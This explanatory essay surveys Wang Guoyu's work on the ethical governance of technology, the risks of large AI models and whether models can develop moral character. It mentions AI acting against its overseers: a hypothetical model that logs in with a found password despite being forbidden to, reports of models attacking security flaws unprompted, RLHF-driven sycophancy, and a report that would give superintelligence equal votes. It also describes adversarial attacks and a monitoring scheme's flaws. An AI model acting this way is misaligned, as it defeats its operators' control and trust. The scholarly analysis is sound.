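# Wang Guoyu on the philosophy of technology and the ethics of AI

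## Who is Wang Guoyu, and what does she mean by ethical governance of technology?

Wang Guoyu (王国豫) is a Chinese philosopher of technology and a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. She directs the CAST–Fudan Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future (the Institute), a joint venture of the university and the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the umbrella organisation for the country's scientific societies. Her field is the ethics of science and technology, or 科技伦理, a term Chinese policymakers and academics use for the ethical questions raised by research, new technologies and their uses. Wang has written on medicine, genetics, brain–computer interfaces and artificial intelligence, often with co-authors. Much of this work concerns the rules, institutions and practices that keep science and technology within ethical bounds, which she calls ethical governance.

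### From German philosophy to Chinese policy

Wang worked in German studies before she turned to technology. According to Fudan University's profile *Guoyu Wang* (2026), she took a first degree in philosophy at Fudan in 1984 and a master's degree in philosophy and German language and literature at the Free University of Berlin in 1997. She taught at Dalian University of Foreign Languages, where she headed an institute for the literature of the German-speaking countries, and moved to Dalian University of Technology in 2002. She completed a doctorate in philosophy there in 2007, under a joint arrangement with the University of Stuttgart, where she was also a visiting professor from 2005 to 2008.

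German technology ethics then became her research subject. Fudan University's faculty page *Wang Guoyu* lists a national project on the field's theoretical foundations and social mechanisms, which ran from 2009 to 2012. In 2018 she published a book, *The Theory and Mechanism of Technical Ethics in Germany*. Both titles pair moral theory with the social mechanisms that put it into practice, and her later writing on governance also discusses the two together.

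Wang returned to Fudan in March 2016 and took charge of its Center for Biomedical Ethics that November. Medicine already had a working system of ethical control called ethics review, in which a committee examines a research or technology project before it starts and keeps checking it while it runs. Wang's projects in these years covered big data and precision medicine, which tailors treatment to a patient's genes and circumstances, so she was working on data ethics and medical ethics at the same time.

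The Institute dates from November 2022. Fudan University's *Institute Overview* links its purpose to a March 2022 call for stronger ethical governance of science and technology, issued in a policy document by the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet. Fudan University's *Postdoctoral Workstation of the Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future* (2026) lists the Institute's tasks, which include research on global health and AI ethics, a journal, master's-level training in applied ethics, and a think tank that serves national strategy. The Institute also aims to develop a distinctively Chinese body of scholarship on the subject. Fudan University's *Ethics for an Intelligent Future* (2025) describes a national forum on ethics in the era of AI that the Institute helped to organise in November 2025. The Institute also launched Mirror, an AI agent for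 ethics review, that year.

Wang also advises government. She sits on the medical ethics subcommittee of the National Ethics Committee and on Shanghai's expert committee on AI ethics and governance, and she chairs the national steering committee for professional degrees in applied ethics. She therefore writes about a system in which she holds office. She can see closely how it works, but readers have reason to examine the standards she would use to judge it. Her colleagues' publications do not necessarily represent her views, even when they appear under the Institute's name, as *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a report by Yang and colleagues (2026), did.

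Wang has kept up her ties with Western philosophers of technology. In 2021 she published a short reply to the American philosopher Carl Mitcham in the journal *Philosophical Trends*. Its title refers to the "big issues" and "small issues" of the philosophy of technology and presents the paper as an answer to a "suspicion" of Mitcham's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, Mitcham uses "humanities philosophy of technology" for work on what technology means for society and culture, as opposed to work on technology itself. She, Mitcham and the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann co-edited *AI Ethics – A Cross-Cultural Dialogue* (Springer, 2026). In one chapter, *A Critique of the Western Understanding of Technology*, published online on 2 July, Coenen (2026) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology argues that fitting AI to human values worldwide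 requires people to give up certain Western ideologies of technology, including pride in technical superiority.

### An ethical order for the digital world

In 2021 Wang and the computer scientist Mei Hong published an article on the ethics of digitisation. They start from the claim that digital technology is producing a second world parallel to the real one. Numbers have long shaped how people see the world and themselves, and digitisation extends this influence. It widens what people can know, raises productivity and changes how they think and behave.

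Wang and Mei argue that a parallel world needs ethical attention of its own because the people and things in it are virtual and "out of domain", meaning detached from the setting they belonged to. Medical records illustrate this, though the example is not theirs. In a clinic, a patient tells a doctor something in confidence, and both know who is listening and what the doctor may do with it. Once the conversation has become data, a stranger can combine it with other data for a purpose neither of them foresaw, and the clinic's customs no longer govern its use. Genetic data are even further detached from their original setting, since a cousin's sample can identify a person who never gave one.

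Wang and Mei review three existing ethical approaches. One is criticism of "dataism", a term popularized by the historian Yuval Noah Harari for the belief that everything is fundamentally a flow of data and has value only to the extent that it contributes to data processing. Such criticism can lead engineers and officials to question an assumption they have stopped noticing, but it offers programmers no guidance on what to build.

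Ethics can be embedded in algorithms and artefacts. The usual example is the speed bump, which slows drivers whether or not they care about the children in the street. Value-sensitive design turns this idea into a method. A design team asks at the outset whom a product will affect and which values are at stake, then builds the chosen values into it. Luo and Li recommend it in *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* as one way to put ethical principles into AI systems. The hard part is choosing the values. An editor's note printed with Xia's *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey by Zhang Xueyi, Zhou Zhou and colleagues that ranked values by how sensitive the public is to them in AI. Designers can learn from such a ranking what people care about, but it won't settle what to do when privacy and safety both rank high and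 the product can't fully protect both.

The remaining approach, responsible innovation, works through law and policy. It asks researchers, companies and the public to anticipate the effects of a technology and to shape them during development, while changes are still cheap. Wang Shuo (2026), in *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research*, traces the European version to the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme and lists six dimensions: public engagement, open access, gender equality, science education, ethics and governance. (Wang Shuo is a doctoral researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing; "Wang" alone here always means Wang Guoyu.)

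Wang and Mei's proposal focuses on people more than code or statutes. They argue that an ethical digital order needs a public able to take part in digital transformation and its governance, so they recommend putting as much effort into the public's digital abilities as into digital infrastructure. This meets a real need in the other approaches, because public engagement achieves little if the public cannot follow the discussion. But training citizens changes governance only where some institution has a duty to listen to them. Someone who understands how a credit-scoring model works, for example, may still have no right to see the score or contest it.

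### Three levels of ethical governance

By the end of 2022, "ethical governance" was an official term in China, and scholars disagreed about what it covered. Wang (2023), in *Three Levels of Ethical Governance of Science and Technology*, says it covers three things, which differ in the role of ethics.

- **Ethics as the object of governance.** Something at the frontier of science or technology violates ethics, and the authorities deal with it.
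- **Ethics as the instrument of governance.** Ethical norms serve as a tool for steering science and technology. Wang stresses that they bind and restrict.
- **Governance that is itself ethical.** Both the process of governing and its purpose must be responsible, must accord with human well-being and must be open to moral justification.

The scheme draws partly on Chinese grammar. The phrase 科技伦理治理 joins the words for science and technology, ethics, and governance without any particles, so it can mean the governance of ethical problems in technology, the governance of technology by ethics, or governance of technology that is itself ethical. Wang keeps all three readings. Her word for "levels", 境界, commonly refers to stages of attainment in learning or character. This suggests that the levels ascend, so a country might punish scandals efficiently, and even have good rules, without yet governing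 well.

An invented example, not taken from Wang's article, makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a hospital uses a large model to decide how soon patients see a specialist. (A large model is an AI model trained on a very large amount of data and adaptable to many tasks. Teng, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Ethics and governance of general models*, call it a "general model".) Before the hospital used the model, everyone waited 30 days. Now its 800 city patients wait 18 days, but its 200 rural patients wait 34, because their medical records contain less information and the model underestimates how ill they are.

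When the health authority investigates the rural patients' longer wait and orders a correction, ethics is the object of governance. When the hospital adopts a rule that no group may wait longer than it did before, has an ethics committee check the model against that rule, and asks the developers to build the rule in, ethics is the instrument. Judging whether the governance is itself ethical means examining the hospital and the authority rather than the model, including whether rural patients had any say in the rule and whether a patient can appeal. Checking for unfairness may also require the hospital to collect more personal data on the people it wants to protect, and someone must justify that too.

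This last kind of question is the most valuable part of the scheme, because a list of rules cannot show that the rules are good or that the right people made them. Wang treats raising those doubts as part of governance instead of leaving it to outside critics.

In her summary of the article, Wang states the standard but doesn't say who should judge whether rules meet it. This matters because if the body that writes the rules also certifies them as justifiable, the demand for ethical governance is reduced again to using ethics as an instrument. An outside judge would be better, but would also exercise power and have to answer for it. Working institutions usually stop this regress by publishing their reasons and allowing appeals. The 2021 article with Mei suggests another possible judge, a public with the skills to take part, though that public would still need a forum and some power over the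 outcome.

Wang's summary also gives no rule for resolving conflicts between levels, and the hospital faces such a conflict. Its rule forbids making any group wait longer, so it must switch off the model. That shortens the wait by four days for each of 200 rural patients but lengthens it by twelve days for each of 800 city patients, saving 800 days of waiting and adding 9,600. Someone who measures well-being by the total will say that the rule fails as good governance. Someone else will reply that a hospital may not speed up care for the majority by making the people it already serves worst wait longer, and that only the rule is morally justifiable. Both can appeal to Wang's criteria, since she asks for well-being and moral justification and does not rank them.

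In *Research on Adaptive Mechanisms of Ethical Review of Science and Technology*, Ma worries that review procedures stay fixed while technology changes and values multiply. Ma's remedy, which could help here, is reflective equilibrium, a method made famous by the philosopher John Rawls in which people adjust their judgements about cases, general principles and background theories until they fit together. The hospital's committee might begin with the judgement that rural patients must not lose out, notice that its rule also penalises everyone else, and learn from the engineers that the problem is sparse records. It could then keep the model for city patients and have doctors rank the rural ones until the records improve. That is a better answer than either of the first two, if the hospital has enough doctors. However, two careful committees can reach different equilibria, which again raises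 the question of who decides.

### Are the concepts clear enough to use?

Chinese research on the ethics of science and technology has grown quickly since 2018, when the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Wang Shuo counts 7,103 articles in leading Chinese journals up to 2024, with about one and a half times as many published in the last six of those years as in all the years before. Over the same period, he argues, the field's central concept has become harder to define. Some authors mean the professional ethics of researchers, such as honesty with data. Others mean the risks of particular technologies, and still others mean how to order a whole society that depends on technology. He warns against using "ethics of science and technology" so loosely that it could cover anything.

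Wang Shuo cites Wang Guoyu twice, both times in support, and draws on the 2023 article for the point that ethical questions about technology call for continuing negotiation and justification more than for a final verdict. His complaint is not a reply to her, but it applies to her scheme. She sorts governance by the role that ethics plays in it, while he sorts ethics by whose conduct is in question, so her levels don't resolve the ambiguity he describes. In the hospital, "a violation of ethics" could be an engineer's faked test result, the rural patients' longer wait, or a slow loss of trust between patients and doctors. These call for different remedies, and probably for different authorities. The two also differ over whose good counts. Wang Guoyu's standard is human well-being, whereas Wang Shuo wants the field to give ethical consideration to technical objects and the natural environment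 too.

His other criticism is that normative work, which argues about what ought to be done, guides practice poorly. He cites a count of more than 200 sets of AI ethics guidelines and recommendations published worldwide between 2016 and 2022, and says that concrete measures have been slow to follow. The count shows that institutions produce principles easily, but it only partly supports his criticism because it doesn't measure what those principles achieved. As a remedy, he proposes empirical research through surveys, case studies, analysis of social media and simulated experiments.

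This is good advice for much of what Wang calls ethical governance. Case studies can uncover violations that no committee has noticed, and an experiment can show whether a rule changes what engineers do. But these methods cannot by themselves show whether governance is morally justifiable. In one of Wang Shuo's own examples, analysis of social media after the gene-editing scandal found that part of the Chinese public put the nation's technological lead above international ethical standards. A government needs to know that, but it could not defend a policy just because many people would support it. To say why the policy was right or wrong, it would need the kind of normative argument that Wang Shuo finds too abstract.

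## What risks does she see in large AI models?

Wang's most detailed account of these risks is the 2022 paper on general models, for which she was the corresponding author. Her co-authors, Teng Yan and Wang Yingchun, were governance researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The paper came out in September, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its examples come from GPT-3 and the image models of the time. The laboratory also builds large models and helped to fund the paper, which is relevant to the paper's discussion of who should review such models.

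### Emergence and homogeneity

Developers used to build a separate model for each task, but they can now adapt one general model to many tasks with a little extra data. Teng and colleagues trace the risks of this approach to two properties, emergence and homogeneity, which a 2021 Stanford University report on such models had identified.

Emergence means that a system changes in kind when its parts interact on a large enough scale, as when water freezes. When developers increase a general model's data, computing power and number of parameters (the values set during training), functions appear that nobody planned. OpenAI's GPT-1 had about 110 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later. An unplanned function may be useful, but nobody will have tested it in advance.

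Homogeneity means that developers in many fields rely on the same few designs and models. One architecture, the Transformer, underlies models for text, images, video and protein structures, and more than 320 applications used GPT-3 by February 2022. A fault in a shared model reaches every product built on it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that any model has a 5% chance of a certain serious fault. If 320 products each ran on a separately built model, about 16 would have the fault. If all 320 ran on one model, the average would still be 16, but there would be a 5% chance that every product had the fault, and there may then be no working alternative. Sharing a model also has an advantage, since one repair can fix all 320 products.

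The paper then looks for risks in algorithms, data and computing power. In algorithms, emergence leads to uncertainty. A model can do well on average and still fail in rare conditions, and a single overall safety score can hide such failures. For example, driving through a green light is nearly always safe, but a driver must still brake for a car that is running the red. Attackers can also cause failures on purpose. In 2015 Google researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, and an image model confidently labelled it a gibbon. OpenAI researchers later stuck a label reading "iPod" on a green apple, and their model put the chance that it was an iPod at 99.7%. People recognise a panda by features such as its black eye patches, but the model relies on statistical associations that its developers did not choose and often cannot explain. According to the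 paper, this does little harm in chess but is a real danger in medical diagnosis, criminal justice and driving.

Training data introduce bias, threats to privacy and toxicity, meaning insulting, hateful or otherwise abusive language. When OpenAI tested its CLIP image model on 10,000 photographs of faces, the model was more likely to class men and people under 20 as criminals, and women as nannies. Developers also collect web pages and forum posts that contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details, and a model can infer further facts from these. Criminals can use leaked details for fraud or impersonation. The authors cite a survey by the company Sensity that found that 96% of published deepfakes were fake pornography and that the great majority of the victims were women.

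For Wang and her co-authors, the computing power that large models need raises questions of energy and justice. They cite estimates that training a language model emits between 0.012 and 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, depending on the model, and most companies use more energy running their models than training them. Rich countries receive most of the benefit, while global warming does most harm to poorer countries and later generations. The estimates date from 2019 and describe models much smaller than today's, but the argument about who benefits and who is harmed does not depend on them.

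### A mirror of the data

Wang and her co-authors see a philosophical problem behind the bias and unreliability of large AI models, which is that people increasingly know the world through these models. They describe this problem using the work of the American philosopher Don Ihde, who distinguished four relations between people, technology and the world.

| Relation | Ihde's scheme | Example | What the person does |
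|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (human–technology) → world | Glasses | Perceives the world through the technology, as if it were part of the body |
| Hermeneutic | human → (technology–world) | A dashboard | Reads the technology's representation of the world |
| Alterity | human → technology–(–world) | Artificial intelligence | Deals with the technology as something other, with some autonomy |
| Background | human → (technology/world) | Heating | Notices the technology only when it fails |

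Teng and colleagues replace "technology" with "model (data)", producing "human–model (data)–world". The word "data" is important because a language model responds to its training data, a selection of what people have written about the world, whereas a temperature gauge on a dashboard responds to the engine. If "bread and" usually comes before "jam" in the data, the model will suggest "jam". If writers mostly mention an ethnic group in hostile contexts, the model will reproduce the hostility and may help to preserve it. Teng and colleagues call this the mirror effect, because a large model reflects its training data, including the prejudices in it, rather than the world itself. Its picture of the world therefore depends on who chose the data, what standard they used and how they defined the main concepts.

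The mirror effect and the model's opacity undermine trust. Someone who reads a model's answer as a report on the world needs it to be accurate, which the mirror effect gives reason to doubt. Someone who works through a model as if through glasses needs the model to be transparent, but nobody can fully follow how a deep neural network gets from input to output, so the user cannot tell which answers to doubt. The authors add that people normally consider a speaker reliable only if the speaker understands what the words mean and what they imply for others. A model relies on correlation instead. They conclude that people must play a larger part "in the loop".

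Understanding is too strict as a general test of trust. Drivers rely on a temperature gauge, which understands nothing, because engineers have checked it against real temperatures. A hospital could similarly trust a diagnostic model if its doctors had compared the model's predictions with what later happened to patients like theirs. The authors' worry is better founded where no such check is possible. For example, no outcome will ever prove to a judge that a model's sentencing advice was just.

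### Who should review a model?

By 2022 developers were trying to correct what their models learned. Some fine-tuned a trained model on a small set of chosen examples, and others cleaned the data before training. DeepMind removed text that Perspective API, a tool for scoring online comments, had marked as toxic. If six out of ten raters mark a comment as toxic, its score is 0.6. The score estimates how likely people are to find the comment offensive, but it doesn't measure how serious the offence is.

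Suppose all ten raters mark a mild insult as toxic, but only three recognise a death threat written in local slang. The insult scores 1.0 and the threat 0.3, so a filter that removes everything above 0.5 deletes the insult and keeps the threat. The scores also depend on who the raters are, since a remark that is harmless in one region may offend people in another. Teng and colleagues want a more diverse group of raters and a graded scale with some basis in ethical theory. A scale of severity would help in this example, but only if some raters knew the slang.

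The authors also object to the power of the companies that provide large models. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages, from the smallest version to the largest, and reviewed every proposed use of early GPT-3, stopping those that looked harmful. The authors accept that such steps reduce risk, but they argue that if providers monopolise the ethical review of what others build on their models, review becomes less effective and users face more risk. A provider has a commercial interest in the uses it approves, and developers it rejects have no other reviewer to turn to.

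They make three proposals. Assessment should be open, with ethics committees drawn from several disciplines, transparent rules, a fair division of power over ethical decisions and third-party review. Ethics should be part of the whole process, from training researchers and users to technical checks on data and finished models. Developers should build values into the design, using value-sensitive design and responsible innovation, and watch how the models in turn regulate people's behaviour. Third-party review addresses the objection to monopoly most directly, but it is also the hardest to achieve without legal force. Outside reviewers need to see data and models that companies keep secret, and the proposals specify no authority that could make a company open them.

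Wang was again the corresponding author of *ESG视角下人工智能大模型风险识别与治理模型* (Shi, Wang and Wang, 2024), which sorts the benefits and risks of large models by the environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria that investors use to judge companies. These criteria focus on what a risk affects, whereas the 2022 paper focused on which part of a model the risk comes from. Energy use would fall under the environment, for example, and bias under society.

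Shi and colleagues call for combining technical measures with new institutions, and they propose four strategies: release, control, pilot and iterate. The choice depends on how long a risk's effects last and how widely they spread. To use examples that are not theirs, errors in one school's homework helper are brief and local, so a regulator might allow its release and correct it later. A model that screened job applicants for a whole country could do lasting harm to millions, so the regulator would want to control it from the start. The scheme is practical because officials can estimate duration and reach before anyone is hurt. But neither criterion measures severity, so a wrong drug dose that leaves one patient in agony for an hour would rate the same as a wrong train time.

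### Loss of control

The 2022 paper describes models that fail by making mistakes, as with the panda and the apple. It does not discuss the loss of human control over AI. A model can also carry out its task competently using methods its operators have forbidden. Suppose a company asks a model to collect prices from a supplier's website but forbids it to log in. The model finds a password in an old file, logs in anyway and delivers a correct list. Better training data or a more accurate picture of the world would not obviously prevent this.

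Two ideas in the paper could have led its authors to the problem. The first is emergence, which already implies that a model may do things nobody planned, and the authors mention that new functions can bring new risks. The mirror effect draws attention away from this, because a mirror shows only what is in front of it. It explains why a model repeats old prejudices better than why it does something new. The second idea is Ihde's alterity relation, in which a technology has some autonomy of its own. The authors give AI as the example of this relation, but then analyse general models only as representations of the world and extensions of the body. That was reasonable in 2022, when GPT-3 mostly produced text and people decided what to do with it. It fits less well once models act for themselves, since putting people "in the loop" helps only if the model waits for their decision before acting.

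Loss of control has since become a common topic in China. Wang Meihua (2026) interviewed AI experts that July for *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？* in the overseas edition of *People's Daily*. Zhang Weiwei of the China Institute of International Studies said possible loss of control was the risk that most deserves vigilance. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University said that some large models had begun that year to show signs of finding and attacking security flaws unprompted. Liang wants more basic research into how models work, together with red lines like those for gene editing, where regulators forbid a practice until scientists understand its consequences.

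### The Institute's report on superintelligence

Wang's Institute addressed the issue in a July 2026 report released with Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Wang neither wrote the report nor advised on it. In *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, the Chinese edition of *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds people in the most important kinds of thought and action, is turning from an imagined problem into a real one. They reject the assumptions that AI develops continuously, that its risks fall into neat levels and that it is only a tool. They argue that a superintelligent system would be a new agent and an "other", the relation that the 2022 paper left undeveloped.

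Yang and colleagues' main concept, "spherical risk", comes from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who held that people always live inside shared spaces that shape them, from the "bubble" of an intimate couple to the "globe" of a nation. Yang and colleagues think that people and AI now form such spaces together. Their example is an American man who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot in 2025 and died by suicide two months later; his father has sued Google. Ordinary risk management identifies a danger, estimates its probability and limits the harm. They argue that this cannot work when the relationship is changing the judgement and feelings of the person at risk. This is a good reason to study users over months instead of testing single answers. Researchers could still use probabilities, for example to compare how often long-term users and other people come to harm.

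As a remedy they propose "intelligent contract ethics", under which people and AI systems live by an agreement that both can revise. Software would watch a system for "ethical friction". At each token (a word or part of a word), it would compare how badly the system and a reference model predicted the text, and add up the differences:

friction = sum of (system's prediction error − reference model's prediction error)

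When the total passes a threshold, a second program looks for conflicting rules, such as a duty to enter a house to save a life and a duty to respect the owner's privacy. Because any conclusion follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic, the program uses a four-valued logic that can mark a statement as both true and false. It suspends the action, and if it cannot reconcile the rules, a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public decides. The committee's ruling becomes a new rule for the system.

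Sending hard cases to people is sensible, but the alarm wrongly relies on prediction error, which measures how unusual a text is rather than how morally difficult it is. A recipe in a rare dialect could set off the alarm, while a fraud in ordinary business language might not. The sample code sets the threshold at 0.5, so a system that predicts each token 0.01 worse than the reference model would exceed it after 51 tokens, whatever the text was about.

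The report also gives two answers to the question of who is in charge. In the technical chapter, the human committee has the final say. A later chapter gives a superintelligent system the same vote as a person whenever the contract is revised, on the ground that a stronger party has no reason to obey a weaker one. If that is true, the system has no evident reason to obey the committee either. Equal votes are also difficult because software can be copied, and the report does not specify whether each copy would have a vote.

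Even people close to the project dispute Yang's view. At a Fudan forum in April 2025, described in Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity's Future* (2025), Yang called superintelligence "a tangible reality". Liu Yongmou of Renmin University of China, who later advised on the 2026 report, called research on it a "dangerous fantasy" and dismissed artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) as a marketing ploy.

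Wang's position in this dispute is unknown. Yang and colleagues cite her three levels of governance in their conclusion, but this does not mean that she shares their claims about superintelligence. The sources found do not show whether she fears a loss of control, expects artificial general intelligence or would support a pause in development, and none of the publications that Fudan University selects for her profile mentions these subjects in its title. She comes closest to them in the 2022 call for a larger human role in the loop, which she and her co-authors justified by the models' inaccuracy and opacity. They did not suggest that a model might evade its operators.

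## Can AI learn morality, and can it make people more moral?

In 2022, Wang and her co-authors called for people to play a larger part "in the loop". AI companies had by then begun to use people's judgements in training, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. RLHF helped turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT, and models began to give much better answers to moral questions. Wang has since examined whether such training can give a model moral character. She has also asked whether AI and other technologies can make people more moral.

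### Training by human feedback

A language model starts by learning to predict the next token in a huge body of text. At this point it may continue a question with an answer, an insult or more questions, since all of these occur on the web. Developers usually have people write good answers to sample questions and train the model to imitate those answers. The model then produces several answers to each new question, and human raters choose the ones they prefer.

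Raters cannot judge every answer a model will ever give, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It assigns each answer a score, r, and the difference between two scores gives a probability:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is about 73%. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices. Finally, the language model answers many more questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most developers subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts far from its earlier behaviour. Otherwise it can end up producing odd text that scores well only because the reward model was not trained on anything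 like it.

A rater may prefer an answer because it is true, kind or flattering, but the reward model receives the same signal in each case. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes one result, sycophancy, in which models favour answers that appeal to evaluators over true ones.

### Dewey's three stages

Wang and nine co-authors discussed character in *Possibilities and challenges in the moral growth of large language models* (2025), published online in December 2024. They saw a similarity between how models had improved and the moral theory of John Dewey, the American pragmatist, who held that people become moral more through experience than by learning a code.

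The theory, as they use it, runs from impulse through habit to character. Impulse is a raw tendency to act, as when a small child grabs a toy. Habit is a tendency that experience has shaped, so that after enough scolding and praise the child asks first. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), Dewey described character as the interpenetration of habits, meaning that a person's habits affect one another. For example, someone with habits of honesty and kindness learns to tell a friend bad news gently.

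Wang and her co-authors tested the comparison with a "beating experiment", a case they examined at three levels: basic moral cognition, judgement in moral dilemmas, and moral behaviour. In everyday terms, these are recognising that beating someone is wrong, judging a beating that would prevent something worse, and acting well when the occasion comes. The paper's abstract reports a significant improvement across the GPT series, which Wang and her co-authors attribute to learning from experience, supported by human feedback. This corresponds to Dewey's account of habit. They conclude that the models have not developed character, possibly because they lack self-consciousness, and that society therefore needs outside governance and legal regulation of AI.

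### Have the models formed moral habits?

Other researchers have also found a large improvement. Tanmay, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023) gave models the Defining Issues Test, in which a person reads a dilemma and ranks the considerations that bear on it. GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-4 later scored about as well as graduate students, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, a research survey by MINT Lab at the Australian National University.

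But a higher score can have several causes. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, found that as ChatGPT became more capable, its answers to the two most famous dilemmas in ethics became decisively more utilitarian, favouring the greatest total good. On a test that gave higher marks to utilitarian answers, this change would appear as growth.

A habit should also hold across situations. Someone who praised loyalty in every questionnaire but ignored it in every concrete case would hardly have a habit of loyalty. MINT Lab reports that the values GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed in the abstract accounted for only 1–10% of the variation in their judgements of concrete cases. People were inconsistent too, but less so, at 17–38%.

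Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for a similar gap between reasons and choices. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and had other models sort more than 600 answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest two stages think about punishment and self-interest, at the middle two about social expectations and rules, and at the highest two about abstract principles such as universal rights. About 20% of human reasoning falls in the top two stages, compared with 86% of the models' answers. Most models' choices fitted their reasons, but some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, regularly argued from abstract principles and then made a choice more typical of the middle stages. Kasat and colleagues suggest that alignment training taught the models to talk like morally mature people without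 teaching them to reason that way, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

The mismatch between reasons and choices is good evidence for this. The high stages are weaker evidence because, as the paper acknowledges, Kohlberg's top stages resemble what RLHF rewards. The paper also treats it as a failure of reasoning that each model stayed at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas. But someone who appeals to rights when discussing both a stolen loaf and a runaway trolley may still be thinking about each case, and we would expect such consistency from a habit. We don't yet know whether the habit extends beyond speech. Moral behaviour is therefore the most informative of the three levels in the beating experiment, provided researchers observe what a model does and don't just ask what it would do.

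Familiar dilemmas make this hard to judge, because they may be in a model's training data. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people on 12 published cases, then on 12 new ones that buried the morally important facts among irrelevant details. In each experiment, nearly 600 judges compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than people on any of five skills, and four models did better at picking out the facts that mattered. On the new cases, three models did worse than people at this. The researchers turned the judges' choices into scores using the same formula as a reward model. Based on these scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win about 53% of its comparisons with people on the published cases and 41% on the new ones.

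This was a small study, and the human answers were unusually good because the researchers picked the best of several for each case. GPT-4o, one of the models they tested, had also helped rewrite the new cases. Professional moral philosophers did no better than other people.

Newer models seem to have overcome this weakness. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar, one of Kilov's co-authors, describes a later test with 1,000 cases. Irrelevant details, surrounding chat transcripts and deliberate distractions barely changed which facts the models picked out, although they badly confused a very small model. The test compares a model's answers with its own answers to the same case without these additions, so it would not reveal a fact that the model missed both times. Still, the 2025 result no longer supports a claim that models are good at ethics only when someone has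 removed the irrelevant details for them.

Lazar finds models weaker at coherence, which comes closer to what Dewey meant by character. The test uses "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the last, such as saving one person, then two, and so on up to seven. Researchers repeatedly ask a model to choose between each rung and some unrelated outcome, and a coherent model should choose higher rungs more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, while a model without the later stages of training scored 10%. Those later stages seem to produce something steadier than impulse, but their effects are incomplete. Lazar suspects that models are less coherent on subjects far from their alignment training, but the lab has not yet tested this.

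### Does character require self-consciousness?

Lazar says an agent has moral character if it understands right and wrong well enough, is disposed to act on that understanding, and has a moral outlook coherent enough for both to persist in unfamiliar situations. Self-consciousness is not among these conditions, and a machine could in principle meet all of them.

Wang and her co-authors have a reason to ask for more. A doctor who notices that she is short with patients at the end of a shift can decide to change, but only if she recognises the habit as hers. If character includes this power to change one's own habits, a being with no sense of itself would seem unable to have character. A chatbot may apologise for being rude, but its developers have to retrain it to change its underlying tendencies.

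The beating experiment cannot settle the matter, however one defines character. If character requires self-consciousness, a model without it has no character even if it behaves well, so the experiment adds nothing. If character is a matter of conduct, the experiment is relevant, but it cannot show that a lack of self-consciousness caused the failure. Showing that would require comparing models with and without self-consciousness, and according to the paper, no model has it. The paper is therefore right to qualify its explanation with "possibly."

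A model's own words don't help show whether it has an inner life either. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of RLHF, points out that the method makes a model sound like a person with thoughts and feelings, for example when it writes "I'm sorry". Good advice doesn't require an inner life, either. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that language models' moral reasoning is "way better than the moral reasoning of an average human", even though they lack self-consciousness, emotion and intention. Studying models' ability to correct themselves would be more useful. Researchers could give a model a record of its past decisions, let it revise its own standing instructions, and see whether it finds and corrects a bias that nobody has pointed out. Success would remove one practical reason for saying that only a conscious being can have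 character, though it would not prove that the model was conscious.

### Teaching reasons as well as answers

The 2025 paper concerns RLHF and the GPT series, but developers now train models in other ways too. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The document replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. The explanations address the problem that raters' preferences come without reasons. But a model could learn to recite these reasons without acting on them, as Kasat and colleagues fear.

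Some evidence comes from a study in which Lazar and colleagues asked models for help in getting round rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd. They added control requests that a model would be right to refuse. The GPT models refused nearly all kinds of request at similarly high rates, while Grok helped with many harmful requests as well as the harmless ones. Claude and Gemini were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Refusing regardless of a rule's purpose looks like a habit without the judgement that ought to guide it. Claude's result fits the idea that teaching models reasons helps, but Gemini did well even though Google appears to put less weight on this kind of training. The study also compared finished products that differ in many ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of a constitution.

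The Chinese psychologists Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) go further. In *Moral Endogeneity in Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Moral Development*, they propose building moral development into the model itself, in six tiers that follow Kohlberg's three broad levels.

| Kohlberg's level | Tiers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | Fencing and embedding | Set absolute limits through rules and punishment, then align the model's goals with chosen values |
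| Conventional | Enlightenment and modelling | Teach awareness of social situations, then altruism through games among AI agents |
| Post-conventional | Cultivation and endogeny | Carry moral learning over to new cases, then derive universal principles |

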